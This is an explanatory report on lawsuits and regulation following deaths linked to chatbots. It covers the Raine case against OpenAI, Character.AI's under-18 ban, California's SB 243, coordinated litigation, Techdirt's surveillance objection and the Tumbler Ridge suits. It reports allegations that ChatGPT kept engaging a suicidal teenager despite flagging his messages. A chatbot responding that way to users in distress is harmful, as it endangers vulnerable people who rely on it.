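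OpenAI had begun some of this work weeks before the Raines sued, introducing reminders to take breaks and announcing that it was developing better ways to detect distress. But it promised parental controls on the day of the lawsuit, which is unlikely to have been a coincidence. Adam's death and the publicity around it probably influenced the timing, and may have influenced the decision itself. Only internal documents could establish how much.

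Later updates dealt more directly with the weakness OpenAI had admitted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI chose that standard, so a reporter testing the claim would need to know what counted as falling short and how many bad responses remained. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates for cases in which signs of risk emerge gradually.

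Character.AI went further in October 2025, announcing that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by late November. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued and before her case settled, so the settlement did not cause it. The company attributed the decision partly to news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits had generated some of that attention but were not the only source of pressure.

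The effect on government is clearest where officials referred to a case by name. *Litigation Case Study*, an account by the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, says that the attorneys general of Delaware and California specifically mentioned the harm to Adam Raine in a September 2025 letter to OpenAI. His father testified at a Senate hearing that month. The Federal Trade Commission also sent orders to seven technology companies in September, but the timing alone does not connect them to the Raine case.

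Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, but their lawsuit did not prompt the bill, which Senator Steve Padilla had introduced in January, before Adam died. Garcia's lawsuit is a more plausible influence, since she sued three months before the bill was introduced and publicly supported it. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for handling expressions of suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue, so enforcement will depend partly on the courts.

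### The current state of the Raine case

The Raine case is now part of a much larger proceeding. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco held a hearing on whether to coordinate lawsuits against OpenAI from several California counties. The Superior Court of California (2026) listed Raine among them. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13. Murphy agreed to coordinate the cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over.

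Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen lawsuits by late July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the new judge the total could reach 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. No reported ruling has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

Coordination lets the families share evidence and may increase the pressure on OpenAI to settle. But it doesn't combine their claims the way the class action that gave authors so much power over Anthropic did. Each family has to prove what happened to one person, and a jury could accept that ChatGPT's safeguards were defective while doubting that the defects caused a particular death.

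In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers also worked on the Raines' original complaint, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In the same week, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI that shared long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggested that a settlement with Meta in August may have encouraged the attorneys general, and noted that many of their claims resembled those against Meta. The states may therefore have been following the example of social media litigation as much as the Raines' case.

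## Responses to the reporting and objections to accountability through lawsuits

People have reposted, quoted and argued over Ars Technica's stories about AI lawsuits, some of which Belanger may not have written. Most of these people were reacting to a court or a company, and hardly anyone discussed how the reporter had told the story. It is therefore hard to tell from these reactions whether readers thought the coverage was fair.

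| Ars Technica item | Evidence that Belanger wrote it |
|---|---|
| "AI industry horrified to face largest copyright class action ever certified", 8 August 2025 | Independent listings confirm her byline |
| "OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats", 4 June 2025 | One search listing credits her |
| "Judge denies creating 'mass surveillance program' harming all ChatGPT users", June 2025 | None found |
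| Social media post about the Anthropic settlement, 27 August 2025 | None found |
| "OpenAI says dead teen violated TOS when he used ChatGPT to plan suicide", late 2025 | None found |

### Specialists and commentators

On 9 August 2025, a blog about copyright reposted the headline and opening of Belanger's article on the Anthropic class action without comment. The blogger evidently thought the article was worth sharing, but the repost doesn't show whether they considered it accurate or slanted.

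NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers, made similar use of Ars Technica later that month. Its *Anthropic Moves to Settle Authors' Class Action Lawsuit* (2025) includes a social media post in which Ars Technica passed on a warning from "AI advocates" that the case could "financially ruin" the industry. Ars Technica was still leading with the industry's fear 19 days after Belanger's headline, even though Anthropic had already agreed to settle. NISO's own summary also mentions the industry's alarm. It wrongly says that the authors brought a "new suit" after the fair use ruling, when the judge had certified a class in their existing suit. Nothing suggests that this mistake came from Ars Technica.

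The headline about Adam Raine may have had more influence on how one reader understood the case. Whitney Grace, writing for ArnoldIT in December 2025, described OpenAI's defence as a claim that Adam had violated the terms of service, the point the headline put first. Grace did not mention OpenAI's main position, that ChatGPT had not caused the death, and called the clause under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk "a way to avoid any accountability".

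Grace shared the moral judgment that the headline encouraged but did not fully take the family's side on the cause of Adam's death. Grace wrote that Adam's underlying conditions caused his death and that ChatGPT made them worse. The first claim is close to OpenAI's argument. Grace had also read the article, which may have mattered more than the headline.

The most expert commentary concerned the order that made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations. In a blog post named after the Ars Technica article, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, software developer Simon Willison called the order "very worrying". He expected some businesses that pay to use OpenAI's models to switch to rivals that could still reliably promise to delete data. He also rejected a theory that OpenAI secretly wanted an excuse to keep everything, since the company was fighting the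 order. He quoted the order directly and did not assess the reporting.

### Readers

The same article attracted the largest discussion, collecting 996 points and 818 comments after ColinWright (2025) shared it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The comments near the top of the thread are about the court's power. One reader asked why a newspaper's accusation should outweigh the rights of hundreds of millions of people, and whether a judge could next make internet providers record everything their customers did. Others answered that a party to a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence even without an order, and that the Times needed real conversations to show how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles.

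A commenter who claimed to be a lawyer guessed that an overworked judge had approved the order in a few minutes and would correct it after hearing from OpenAI. The judge did not quickly correct it. Later in June, merksittich (2025) posted Ars Technica's follow-up, in which the judge denied creating a "mass surveillance program", and Willison reports that the obligation lasted until 9 October, with some exceptions after that. Another commenter said they were deleting their stored chats from ChatGPT and similar services, so coverage of a procedural order can change what users do even if it doesn't change their views of the law.

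On another forum, the Straight Dope message board, *FYI* warned ChatGPT users about the order and linked to a copy of it on Ars Technica's server. By publishing the order, Ars Technica let readers check its reporting.

If Belanger wrote the June article, as the search listing indicates, its headline is better evidence than the August one that she presents courts as regulators, because it shows a court telling a company how to handle its data. But the headline leads with OpenAI's protest, and the words "including deleted chats" draw attention to users whom the order might harm. Both choices suggest that she doesn't treat lawsuits as an unqualified good.

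### Criticism

Brief searches found no published criticism of Belanger's accuracy or fairness, no interview with her about this work, no award for it and no citation of it in research preprints. The searches did not cover law reviews, Ars Technica's corrections or replies from the companies, so such responses may well exist.

*The AI Copyright Hype* (2024), which the technology policy blog Techdirt republished from Authors Alliance, criticizes AI copyright headlines in general. It does not name Belanger or Ars Technica, but its criticism can still be used to test Belanger's reporting. It objects to headlines such as "Artists Land a Win in Class Action Lawsuit Against A.I. Companies" because the judge had only allowed some of the artists' claims to continue. At that stage, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide whether they would add up to a plausible legal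 claim, so allowing a claim to continue proves very little.

Belanger's August headline mostly passes this test because it reported a procedural step and did not present it as a victory. The criticism would apply better to a headline that treated a newly filed lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot as proof that the company was at fault.

### Techdirt's surveillance objection

A more serious objection is to the policy of holding AI companies liable. In September 2025, Techdirt argued that the demand to hold OpenAI responsible for Adam Raine's death would lead to more surveillance and little extra safety. The article doesn't mention Belanger or Ars Technica, and it bases its account of the case on The New York Times and the family's lawsuit.

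Techdirt argued mainly that lawsuits give companies an incentive to shift risk and monitor their users rather than develop better judgment. As evidence, it cited OpenAI's statement on how it handles users it detects planning to harm others. OpenAI said a small team reviews their conversations and can ban their accounts, and the company may tell the police if the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Techdirt doubted that OpenAI's staff would know when calling the police might make things worse, since some suicidal people provoke officers into shooting them.

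Techdirt also thought it wrong in principle to blame a third party for a suicide. It argued that the decision belongs to the person who makes it, and that a legal system that blamed others could let people use their own deaths as revenge. The writer recalled a high school friend who apparently died by suicide after a relationship ended, and asked whether the former partner should have been sued too. Techdirt favored funding mental health care and reducing the stigma of asking for help.

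The incentive argument is plausible, but Techdirt's evidence for it is weaker than it looks. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its policy of reporting conversations to the police would therefore not have applied to one like Adam's, and OpenAI had ruled out the kind of police visit that worried Techdirt most.

The scanning also predated the Raines' lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have caused it, though it may have led OpenAI to say more about its monitoring or to involve the police more readily. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's account for possible violence in June 2025, two months before the Raines sued, and that the company had banned it. The Raines also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages.

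### The case for liability

Some of the best replies came from Techdirt's own readers. One argued that people can make their own choices and still be influenced, especially when vulnerable. This reader also thought the effect of liability depends on how the law shapes a company's incentives, and pointed out that thousands of existing regulations work this way. Another compared ChatGPT to a chainsaw, saying the law protects the manufacturer when a customer ignores the safety instructions, but not when the saw jumps out of the hands of someone who followed them.

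The chainsaw comparison fits the dispute over whether Adam misused ChatGPT or the product was defective, which Techdirt's objection does not settle.

The Raines' requests also show that liability need not mean reporting people to the police. They wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide methods, which would restrict the chatbot but leave the user's privacy largely intact. Some of their other requests would reduce privacy more, because age checks require personal information and an alert to a parent reveals something a teenager may have wanted to keep secret. As the first reader admitted, there is a trade-off, but many people who object to police reports would accept an automatic refusal.

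OpenAI's first response to the lawsuit was also unlikely to be its last. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examined 43 challenges to AI and other algorithmic systems and found that change came through long negotiation, in which the organisations responsible often tried to absorb, defer or deflect the blame. OpenAI later reported fewer bad responses in conversations about self-harm, an improvement that Techdirt's account of corporate incentives doesn't predict.

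Techdirt's free speech argument relied on older cases about books. In one, Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, people ate poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia had described as safe, and the court did not hold the publisher liable. Techdirt explained that the publisher had not known about the error. The Raines, by contrast, allege that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger. ChatGPT was also answering one teenager's questions, whereas a book gives every reader the same text.

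The early Florida ruling in the Character.AI case left the free speech question open. Another possible defence is Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), no court had ruled by October 2025 on whether Section 230 also covers AI-generated text.

Lawsuits are still necessary because new statutes leave gaps. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* points out that recent laws on companion chatbots cover explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but miss distress that emerges gradually. General-purpose assistants have also fallen outside the narrow definitions in Britain's Online Safety Act. A family whose case these laws don't cover may have no way except a lawsuit to make a company explain itself.

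A company that wants to withhold evidence can also find privacy a convenient argument. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how OpenAI cited users' privacy when it resisted preserving conversations, and commercial reasons when it withheld details of its training data. OpenAI let the plaintiffs inspect that data only in a tightly controlled environment, so they had to search it themselves even though OpenAI knew it far better. This doesn't make the privacy concerns insincere, and Willison, who had no stake in OpenAI's defence, shared them.

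Altman proposed an "AI privilege" that would treat talking to an AI like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Its effect on lawsuits would depend on who could waive it. If users or their families could, the privilege would keep their conversations out of other people's lawsuits while still letting them use those conversations in their own. If the company could invoke it against them, families like the Raines might lose their most important evidence.

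### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The surveillance objection is stronger when people sue a company for failing to report a user. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had not told the police about the account.

On 2 September 2026, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed several lawsuits against OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. British Columbia's government sued later that month. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian, says the province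 wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

If these plaintiffs win, OpenAI will have a strong reason to report more people, including many who would never hurt anyone. Failing to report an attacker could cost the company a great deal of money, while a mistaken report would mostly harm the user. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, had warned in March that this kind of liability would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The families could reply that OpenAI was already watching, and that its review of a conversation about gun violence compromised the user's privacy but protected nobody because the company didn't warn anyone.

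But OpenAI also faced political pressure to report more. Canada's justice minister had said that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports that by 26 February the company had said it would have alerted the police under its new rules. Altman also promised Canadian officials that OpenAI would report threats directly to the national police and re-examine accounts it had already flagged. The headline of QOSHE's *OpenAI’s safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren’t AI regulation* (2026) called those promises surveillance. OpenAI made them months before the province sued, so Techdirt's objection applies to political pressure as well as to lawsuits.

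A statute could at least make the duty to report narrower and clearer. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes requiring companies to report clear threats and having an independent group of experts decide the difficult cases. This would take some of the hardest decisions away from employees whose company could be sued over a wrong guess. Strangers would still read users' conversations, however, and *Closing the Reporting Gap* concedes that a reporting law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it may have been unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent.
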